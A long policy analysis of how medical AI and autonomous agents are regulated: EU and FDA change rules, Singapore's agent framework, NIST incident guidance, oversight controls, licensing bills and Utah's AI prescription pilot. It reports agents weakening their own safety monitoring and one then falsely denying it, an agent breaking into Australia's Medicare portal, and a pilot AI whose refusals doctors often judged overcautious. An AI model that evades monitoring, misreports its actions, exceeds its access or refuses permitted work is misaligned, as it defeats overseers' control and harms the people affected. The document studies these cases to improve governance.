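Dabek and his colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One may be the work involved. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* that lawyers warned companies not to underestimate the time these plans take. A company also has to know, before it sells the product, which improvements it will want to make later. This may be especially difficult for a start-up building on a model that another company controls.

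### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes do not if the provider defined them during the first assessment and described them in the system's technical documentation.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two problems for medical software. The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define future changes, and "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under that regulation, a company handles most changes through its quality system and its notified body, the outside organisation that assesses the device. The insulin app's provider could therefore have to answer two different legal questions about the same replacement model.

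The FDA's guidance gives companies a more detailed template. In 2023 the agency also published principles with the Canadian and British regulators, under which makers should clearly define planned changes and be able to verify them. A European provider could borrow this structure, but American authorisation wouldn't settle whether a change is substantial under EU law.

The AI Act's test also depends on what a change does. Replacing the model in a recruitment system might leave the system's accuracy unchanged, or it might cause the system to start rejecting qualified older applicants. The provider can't tell which from a version number, so it has to know that something has changed and test the system before it can classify the change.

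### Seven ways a frontier system can change

A plan works best for changes that are specific, testable and within the device's intended use. No regulator has ruled on all the changes below, but applying the FDA's criteria suggests the following limits:

| Change | Example | What a plan could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The app's maker trains a model on new patient conversations | The data, method and pass marks |
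| Vendor update | The developer changes the model behind the app | The tests, if the maker learns of the update in time |
| New prompts | The maker rewrites the app's standing instructions | Which instructions may change, and the tests |
| New tools | The hospital agent gains access to the pharmacy system | New sources of familiar data, but rarely new kinds of action |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes from earlier cases | What it may store and for how long, but not every effect |
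| Wider permissions | The agent may order tests without a doctor's approval | Usually nothing, because the device gains a new function |
| Self-modification | The agent rewrites its own instructions after a mistake | Boundaries and a testing process, but not the individual changes |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a spelling mistake in the app's prompt would not need a regulatory application, but deleting one sentence that tells it to stop when a patient reports chest pain could be more dangerous than months of retraining. A maker could list the permitted edits and run the same safety tests after each one, which would fit the existing guidance fairly well.

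Changes to tools and permissions are harder because they alter what the system can do. Letting the agent read potassium results from a second laboratory resembles adding one of the new data sources that the FDA allows in a plan. Letting it cancel a prescription looks more like the FDA's example of skin software that starts dealing directly with patients, because the original plan didn't address the risks. The hospital might make this change in a settings menu without changing the model.

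Memory can change an agent's behaviour without an update. Two hospitals could start with identical agents and, six months later, have agents that treat the same result differently because each has stored different cases. A plan can include such local changes if it describes the conditions that cause them. But Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require verification after release when the design changes, whereas generative AI can drift without a distinct modification. A maker could compare copies from different hospitals on the same cases, or regularly clear their memories, though this would lose some of the benefit of having memory.

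An agent that improves itself would combine these problems. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical agents that improve through interaction with their environment as an aspiration rather than an existing capability. *Beyond Federated Learning* (Li, Funk and Saeed, 2026) proposes one design, in which agents at different hospitals would share structured records of their reasoning and its outcomes, but not raw patient data. Each agent could then look up relevant cases from other hospitals, be trained further on them, or revise the templates that guide its reasoning.

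An agent might learn from another hospital to order a particular heart scan when a patient's chest pain and blood tests conflict. The maker couldn't have listed that lesson in its original application because nobody knew it yet. But the maker could define a process in which the agent proposes a revision, the maker tests it on cases the agent has never seen, and only a version that passes is used on patients.

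This would turn self-modification into a series of ordinary updates. But if the agent proposed one revision a day and each test used 1,590 new cases, the maker would need about 580,000 cases a year. Reusing cases would reduce that number, but the agent's successive revisions could become fitted to the test. Testing the revisions in batches every three months would reduce it to 6,360, but the agent would go without its latest lessons for much of each quarter.

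### When the model's developer makes the change

The maker of the insulin app is responsible to the FDA for the app's model, even if another company controls it. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 seeks comment on how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's foundation model. The FDA also considers options for changes after release generally, ranging from having the maker record a change in its quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would be one way to manage changes that the maker can anticipate.

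The simplest protection is a contract that lets the app's maker keep using a fixed version of the model and requires the developer to announce any replacement. The maker can then test the new version before switching. But this works only while the developer keeps the old version running. The FDA's guidance suggests that makers consider a plan for returning to an earlier version if an update goes wrong, which the app's maker can't do if the earlier model no longer exists.

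If the app's maker isn't told about an update, it has to discover the change from the app's behaviour. Suppose a silent update raises the rate of dangerous errors from 2 to 3 per cent of conversations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided 5 per cent test, clinicians would have to review about 1,400 conversations. At 20 a day, this would take ten weeks. If patients had 10,000 conversations a day with the app, the update would cause about 7,000 additional dangerous errors in that time.

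Running a fixed set of test cases every night would be much faster. It could reveal a change in the model within a day, if the change affected those cases. It could miss a change that appears only in long conversations or with unusual patients, so the maker would need both methods. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the device maker's own model.

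The FDA also asks about a voluntary master file for foundation models. A developer would give the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. The developer would not have to disclose trade secrets to every customer, and reviewers could use the same background information for many devices.

A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. This is sensible, because the same model could be safe in an app that records glucose readings and dangerous in one that adjusts insulin without a doctor.

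The file would be most useful if developers updated it before changing their models and told the affected device makers. Otherwise, an application could refer to a description of a model that patients no longer use. Developers would also need to see a benefit in joining a voluntary scheme. A company that earns little from medical devices may not want to open its records to the FDA, or to delay an update for its other customers while a few device makers test it.

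### Accepting more uncertainty before release

Because no premarket test can cover every conversation, the FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept greater uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring after release. Makers might repeat benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks how to divide this work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

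The case for this trade is strongest where regulators would learn little from further testing before release. A month of careful use might reveal how real patients phrase a question that the simulation's designers never considered, while testing with another thousand simulated patients can't. Waiting can also harm patients, because someone who struggles to adjust insulin between appointments may be safer with an imperfect app under close supervision than with no help.

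Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes concentrating additional monitoring on AI devices that are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and relying on existing safety processes for the rest. A regulator could then examine the insulin app's conversations closely, because it wouldn't demand the same effort for software that gives the same answer every time. But the regulator would have to decide which devices are unpredictable, and an unannounced vendor update could move a device from the safer group to the riskier one.

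The main argument against the trade is that it exposes patients to uncertain risks while makers collect the evidence. Monitoring can also miss serious harm. If the app recommends too much insulin and the patient's blood sugar falls, the patient may blame a missed meal and never report the app. The example's figure of ten weeks of clinician review is based on reviewers recognising every dangerous error. If they recognised only half, detection would take even longer.

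Recalls of AI medical devices show that problems emerge after release, but not how much premarket testing is enough. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them were associated with 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Supporters of accepting less premarket testing in exchange for monitoring can say that monitoring found these faults quickly, while opponents can say that better testing might have found them before any patient was affected. The recall counts also exclude faults that nobody noticed.

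Lenz recalls that earlier guidance already allowed the FDA to authorise some devices before questions about their effectiveness were settled and rely on later data, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the postmarket ideas in the new paper may require additional legal powers. A PCCP wouldn't provide those powers, because section 515C requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes.

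The trade-off would be easier to defend if the maker added patients only as evidence accumulated. It could offer the app to 500 patients, have clinicians review every conversation, and expand only if the error rate stayed below a limit fixed in advance. It would also need a working earlier version to return to and someone with the authority to stop the expansion. Monitoring 500,000 patients from the first day would produce data faster, but a bad update would reach all of them before anyone had analysed the data.

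Even quickly restoring the hospital agent's previous version may be too late. Doing so prevents further mistakes, but it doesn't recall a message that led a patient to skip a dose. An agent that acts on its own therefore needs live supervision as well as monitoring, particularly before irreversible actions.

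## Permissions, identity and supervision for agents

Live supervision works only if someone has decided beforehand what an agent may do alone, when it must ask permission, and who can stop it. Governments published a lot of guidance on these decisions in 2026, nearly all of it voluntary, and Singapore's is the most detailed.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, produced it. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them, and has four parts.

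**Bounding risks in advance.** The deployer chooses suitable tasks and then limits what the agent can do. IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent's tools permit from its freedom to decide when and how to act. An agent can do more damage if it handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely to go wrong if its task is complex or it reads outside material, in which an attacker can plant instructions. The deployer can remove tools, make the agent follow a written procedure, or run it in an isolated environment. The deployer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

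**Making humans accountable.** Senior managers set the permitted uses, product teams test and monitor the agent, security staff look for weaknesses, and employees who use it report faults. Contracts should specify outside suppliers' responsibilities. If a supplier's product cannot log what the agent does, IMDA suggests finding another product or giving the agent less to do. People must approve certain actions, and the organisation should train them and audit how well they do this.

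Before release, the deployer tests whether the agent completes whole tasks, follows company policy and calls the right tools in the right order. If several agents work together, the deployer also needs to test them as a group. The deployer then releases the agent gradually, perhaps to experienced staff first, and monitors it continuously.

**End-user responsibility.** People should know when they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and whom to contact if it fails. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly to keep their own skills. A junior doctor who never interprets a potassium result may later be unable to tell when the agent has misread one.

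This last part suits employees better than patients. IMDA suggests that a deployer might ask users to double-check everything an agent tells them, but a hospital can't leave that to a patient who has no way to check an agent's report that his potassium is normal.

IMDA published an updated version of the framework on 20 May. The update keeps the four parts and draws on feedback from more than 60 organisations, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes new case studies and advice on groups of agents, agents from other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

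### Guidance from other governments

In the United States, most of the work has come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes a NIST concept paper of 5 February that proposed a demonstration of how companies could identify agents and control their access. On 17 February, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series on agent identity, appeared in late October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December.

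The most concrete American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA. It calls AI "super intelligence", the federal government's current term. Its ten practices are mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They range from limiting an agent's access before an incident to shutting it down, checking the containment before restarting it, and telling the affected parties, the government and the public.

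The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. If the hospital agent broke its rules by messaging patients before a clinician had seen their results, that could be a control incident. It would not be one if the agent sent the messages because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a document, since the agent would then be following somebody's instruction. The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but the effect on patients is the same in both cases.

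None of these documents creates a legal duty. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Inside Global Tech reports that the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities have commented on agents. Their guidance concerns privacy law, which already applies to a hospital that lets an agent read patient records.

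### Human oversight in the AI Act

A binding duty to supervise comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
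- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 26, the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital therefore couldn't comply by naming a receptionist as supervisor, or a doctor who isn't allowed to switch the agent off.

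Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A doctor who watches the agent and can stop it may be enough for actions that the hospital can undo, such as a test order that a nurse has not yet carried out. But nobody can reverse a message that a patient has read, so the power to override such an action means little unless the doctor can use it before the agent acts. This is a strong argument for requiring approval of irreversible actions, even though the Article doesn't mention it.

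The duty also depends on what the provider builds. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. If the agent's provider shows the hospital only the final message and not the results behind it, even a well-trained doctor will struggle to spot a mistake.

It is unclear whether the Article applies to agents with no particular purpose. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) argues that a general-purpose system is high-risk only if its provider specifically intends a high-risk use. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published a month later, take nearly the opposite view of systems that providers advertise for everything. Even for systems that are clearly high-risk, the duty has not yet taken effect.

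### Five controls for the hospital agent

The frameworks rely on much the same controls: limited permissions, an identity for each agent, logs of what it does, human approval for some actions, and a way to stop it. To apply them to the agent that follows up potassium results, the hospital could start by asking how easily it can undo each of the agent's actions.

| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | Possible rule |
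|---|---|---|
| Read a listed patient's potassium results | It leaves the record unchanged | Allowed |
| Alert the duty doctor | Yes, with a correction | Allowed |
| Order a test from the approved list | Until staff take the blood | Allowed, within a daily limit |
| Message a patient about a result | No | A doctor approves the text |
| Cancel a prescription | Not if the patient has missed doses | Blocked |

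The alert needs no approval because a delay in reporting a dangerous result is riskier than a false alarm. An unnecessary call to the duty doctor does little harm, even at three in the morning.

#### Permissions

An agent told never to cancel prescriptions might do so anyway, but it can't if its account doesn't have permission to cancel them. Even technical limits need testing, though. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses.

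IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, a ward clerk who is not allowed to order blood tests could not order one through the agent. The rule is harder to apply when one agent works for both a clerk and a consultant, or creates other agents to help it, and IMDA acknowledges that present login systems handle such cases poorly. The hospital could tie each task to the person who requested it and let the agent use only that person's permissions, subject to the agent's own limits.

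Permissions restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, but they don't ensure that it chooses well among them. An agent permitted to order potassium tests can still order one for the wrong patient.

#### Identity and logs

If the agent worked through a doctor's account, the records would show that the doctor had ordered every test. IMDA therefore recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and record whether the agent acted independently or for a named user.

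Patients also need to know when an AI agent is writing to them. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, people who interact directly with an AI system must generally be able to tell that they are doing so. Hacker and Holweg read "directly" narrowly, to cover a chat but not an email from an agent. On that reading, the hospital might not have to label any of the agent's messages about test results. It would still have good reason to label them, because a patient who thinks a nurse wrote a message may follow it without question.

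A useful log would show which result the agent read, when the laboratory produced it, which tool the agent called and who approved the action. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The agent should not be able to alter the logs.

#### Approval and stopping

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Approval requests should be short. A doctor can judge "potassium 6.8 this morning, 4.9 last week, message tells patient to come in now" much faster than three pages of the agent's reasoning. If a plan is complicated, it may be better to let her edit it than to let her only approve or reject it.

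Stopping an agent safely requires a fallback. If the hospital switches off the agent at noon, someone still has to read the results that arrive at 12:05. They could go to the duty doctor automatically, but only if the hospital has arranged this in advance and the doctor has time to read them.

### Regulating the layer that coordinates agents

The hospital may run several agents, such as one to read results, one to order tests and one to write to patients. Hacker and Holweg explain that small agents are cheaper to build and test, and easier to reuse. An "orchestration layer" must then coordinate the agents by dividing up the work, assigning each part, passing information between them, settling conflicts, retrying failed steps and deciding when to pause for human approval.

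They argue that oversight should shift towards this layer, because interactions between agents create risks that no single agent has. Suppose the ordering agent requests a blood test but the confirmation gets lost. The coordinator assumes the request failed and repeats it twice, so a nurse takes blood three times. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, so a regulator that examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

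Regulating the coordinator would also put responsibility where many important choices occur, including when to involve a person. Hacker and Holweg would add a "traffic light" system, in which a task's operational risk determines what authorisation it needs. They would also add a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

Their proposal works best where there is a coordinator. IMDA also describes "swarms", in which agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed. A regulator could still set rules for the channels between them, such as which agents may communicate and what they may pass on, but it may have no central component to inspect.

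Mistakes can spread through those channels. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent invents a stock figure and the agents after it order too much or too little. In the hospital, a single misread potassium result could lead to a needless blood test and a frightening message. IMDA advises deployers to test how one compromised agent affects the others. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to limit communication between agents to intended channels, so that the agents can't coordinate without authorisation.

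### What developers disclose

A hospital may have trouble finding out whether an agent it wants to buy has these controls. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They collected 45 pieces of information about each from public documents and demonstrations, then gave the developers four weeks to make corrections. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

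Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56 per cent. The share was highest for agents that businesses use to automate work, at 66 per cent, and was 44 per cent for chat-based agents.

| Control | What the researchers found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Stopping | 20 documented a way to pause or stop; 4 that act autonomously documented none |
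| Logs | 10 gave detailed records of actions and reasoning; 12 offered no usage monitoring beyond notices about usage limits |
| Identity online | 7 published stable details that websites can check; 1 signed its web requests cryptographically |
| Telling people it is AI | 21 had no documented default |
| Outside safety testing | 23 had no public information |

Six agents explicitly presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary person's browser would. On some business platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping all of them, so a hospital with a faulty messaging agent might also have to switch off the one that alerts doctors.

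An agent designed to require approval can also end up running without it. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically after an event can run without it. A hospital agent that starts whenever a new test result arrives could therefore act without approval. Staufer and colleagues note that neither the platform nor the customer can see everything the other has contributed to such an agent.

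The index measures disclosure, not safety, since a developer may have good controls that it doesn't describe publicly. It also leaves out specialised agents, such as those built for medicine, and agents that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare breach

The best public evidence about internal agents comes from OpenAI. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied it, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The cases can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because they don't include the number of tasks the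 agents completed without trouble. They do support keeping an agent's monitoring outside its control and not relying on its account of what it did.

The most serious case for a government involved Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

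| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency notifies Australia's cyber intelligence service |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

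OpenAI notified the government by email 84 days after the breach. The company took about eight weeks to notice the breach and nearly four more to send the email. It found the breach by reviewing past activity, so it evidently had records, but records are of little help until someone reads them. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account after its investigation, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

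The Australian side was slow too. Twelve days passed between the email and the agency's first questions to OpenAI, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays in Canberra. In one of their practices, the American agencies ask companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Governments need an equivalent channel that staff check more than once a day.

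Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government launched an urgent review (Sandle, 2026, *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*).

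Product rules and deployer frameworks both fit this case badly. The breach was found in a review of training and evaluation, which take place before a product reaches customers. Services Australia hadn't bought the agent, so it couldn't set permissions or name a supervisor. Singapore's framework covers how organisations should control the agents they deploy, but it offers little help to an organisation attacked by somebody else's agent. The American practices fit better because they apply to the company doing the training.

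### Does approval become a formality?

IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". People who approve hundreds of correct requests come to expect the next one to be correct too. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* raises the broader problem that monitoring and enforcement developed for human agents may fail when software very quickly makes decisions that nobody can interpret.

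How many mistakes a reviewer catches depends heavily on the number of requests, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hospital's agents propose 500 actions a day, five of which are wrong, and a doctor catches 80 per cent of mistakes when she spends two minutes on each request. Reviewing all 500 would take her nearly 17 hours. If she has only 100 minutes, she can spend 12 seconds on each and may catch just one of the five mistakes.

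Now suppose the hospital sends her only the 50 riskiest requests, which contain four of the five mistakes. She has two minutes for each request and catches 3.2 mistakes on average. Asking her for fewer approvals therefore reduces the number of mistakes that get through from four to 1.8.

The improvement depends on choosing the right 50 requests. If they contained only one of the mistakes, 4.2 mistakes would get through on average, slightly more than when she rushed through everything. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) states that human oversight is meaningful only if the layer that triggers it is well calibrated. The hospital therefore needs to test the rule that selects requests as carefully as it tests the agent.

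IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. The hospital could also test its doctors by mixing deliberately wrong requests with real ones and blocking the planted requests from taking effect. If the doctors caught 40 of 50 planted requests, their true detection rate would probably be between about 67 and 89 per cent. If they caught only ten, the hospital would know that their review misses most wrong requests.

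Another reply is that agents need less human attention if the technology around them constrains them more. The Regulatory Review summarises an article by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who argue that the infrastructure connecting agents and developers already constrains agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents. This is persuasive for the blocked prescription, because the block works without a doctor watching. But OpenAI's incidents show that a leading developer's technical limits can fail, and a permission setting can't determine whether a particular patient should receive a particular message. Requiring approval is most worthwhile for decisions like that one, where the action is sometimes right and the hospital can't undo it.

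### Can voluntary rules work?

Companies can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty, and Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting looks insufficient. But the index can't show that the new frameworks have failed, because its data end three weeks before Singapore published the first of them. Repeating the index for 2026 would be a fairer test, and would suggest failure if stop controls and logs were no easier to find.

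Supporters can point out that IMDA revised its framework within four months, while the EU postponed its binding high-risk duties by a year or more. A detailed law on agent identity written in early 2026 might have required login methods that engineers were already replacing.

Voluntary standards can also gain force indirectly. Pillsbury, a law firm, expects NIST's work to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. A hospital could refuse to buy any agent that lacks individual stop controls, and if a large health system did so, it might change the market faster than a regulator would. The buyer's lawyers could copy the requirements from IMDA's framework into the contract.

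That route protects buyers, but Services Australia was not a buyer and had no contract in which to demand logs, limits or prompt notice. For people and organisations that never chose to deal with an agent, the law has to impose a duty to contain it and report its failures.

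## Licensing AI systems as practitioners or operators

A duty to contain an agent has little effect unless some authority can stop a company that violates that duty. Professional licensing gives an authority that power. Doctors and bus drivers need a licence to work, and the body that issues it can later restrict or revoke it. Several American proposals would extend this arrangement to AI. Utah already has a similar arrangement for prescriptions, and California has one for driverless cars.

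Product clearance approves an item for a stated use, while a licence allows a practitioner to work within a scope of practice that includes cases nobody described in advance. Practitioners are supervised less closely as they gain experience, and a new resident does not need fresh approval each time she learns something. A licensing board can also act on conduct alone. It can suspend a surgeon who operates while drunk even if the patient recovers, whereas a product regulator looks for a fault in the device or in how the company made and sold it.

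### Exams and a residency for software

In their article, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that device rules suit narrow tools and come under strain when one model can do many kinds of clinical work. They would license such models instead. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, sets out how their scheme would match the parts of a doctor's licence:

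| For a doctor | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| National exams | Tests of competencies fixed in advance |
| Residency | A supervised pilot at an accredited health system |
| Scope of practice | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy |
| Hospital privileges | Each hospital chooses which licensed functions to allow, and can withdraw them |
| Continuing education | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical results |
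| Discipline | Probation, required patches, suspension or revocation, and a public database |

Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme. Otherwise, the FDA could remain responsible for assessing systems before release and state medical boards could handle complaints, so that developers would not have to apply to all 50 states.

A second proposal, published in *JAMA* in April 2026 by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, gives a more specific standard. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system would have to score at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision on a set number of patients. The licence would cover a defined scope in that setting and would need renewing every year or two. In a rural clinic that had lost its doctors, for example,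 the system might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. States would still regulate scope of practice and supervision. Hospitals would have to test each system on their own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over. As an example of this risk, they cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection.

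### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The most detailed legal text comes from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a template for state legislatures, and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced licensing bills, many of them based on Cicero's template. The licence holder would be the company that operates the AI. Each licence combines a class, which depends mainly on the service's legal basis, with a level of autonomy:

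| Part of the licence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Class A | Clinical services that rely on state authority and not on FDA clearance |
| Class B | Software that the FDA has cleared or approved as a device |
| Class C | Therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis |
| L0 | Exempt systems whose operators want a licence anyway, for instance to bill insurers |
| L1 | Advice on critical or time-sensitive conditions |
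| L2 | Action under a clinician who can intervene |
| L3 | Action without human supervision of each case |

The hospital agent that orders potassium tests on its own would need an L3 licence, or L2 if a doctor supervised it and could intervene. The chat service that a man asks about insulin before dinner would probably need no licence. The bill's definition of a clinical service covers systems that people "reasonably" use for clinical work, even if the maker states a different purpose, but it exempts advice on chronic, non-critical conditions.

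New licensees would normally spend two years on a provisional licence, during which the state could cap patient numbers or require doctors to review cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician. The company would need malpractice insurance and a medical director, and the state could suspend the licence if the system's performance declined.

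Several provisions weaken that supervision. If the state missed its deadline for deciding on an application, generally 90 days, the company could get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. Any general rule that materially restricted what licensees may do would need six votes on a nine-member board, so the four members who fill the seats for experts in fields such as technology, ethics and health administration could block it by voting together. Limits on patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients with several chronic conditions if a doctor referred them, although these patients are among the most likely to suffer a drug error.

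The bill also requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their system for two years so that an investigator can replay a decision. But it exempts components the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. If the hospital agent ran on another company's frontier model, the investigator could recover the agent's prompts but perhaps not the model that processed them.

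Cicero responds to demands for more caution by arguing that patients already suffer from a shortage of doctors, and that people will use AI for their health whether or not the law provides for it. These are good reasons to create a legal route, but they don't justify requiring a two-thirds vote before a regulator can narrow that route after finding a problem.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone furthest in practice. A 2024 state law lets its AI office temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with the company Doctronic allows an AI system to renew prescriptions written by a licensed clinician. The service launched in January 2026.

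The patient proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks whether the drug is working and whether there are any side effects, other medicines, allergies or recent illnesses. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and the original agreement limited it to 192 drugs. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

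Supervision was to loosen in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because safe renewals of hay fever tablets are no evidence that blood thinners will be renewed safely. But the sample is still small, and even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is below about 1.2 per cent.

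The last phase would be poor at finding rare errors. Suppose the system makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals and handles 10,000 a month. Doctors who checked a random 5 per cent would miss all ten errors in about 60 per cent of months.

#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31 per cent of the system's refusals too cautious.

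For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. Doctors queried 65 of these, and neither doctor accepted about 22. The 97 per cent figure overstates how well the system performed, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had queried, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, using the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the reviewer might not know about it either. The state has begun an independent review.

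After about three months, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Disagreements between the AI and doctors had carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that users could deliberately exploit, and there was no robust evidence yet of benefits to patients. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

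#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension, arguing that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It added that the board's role was advisory.

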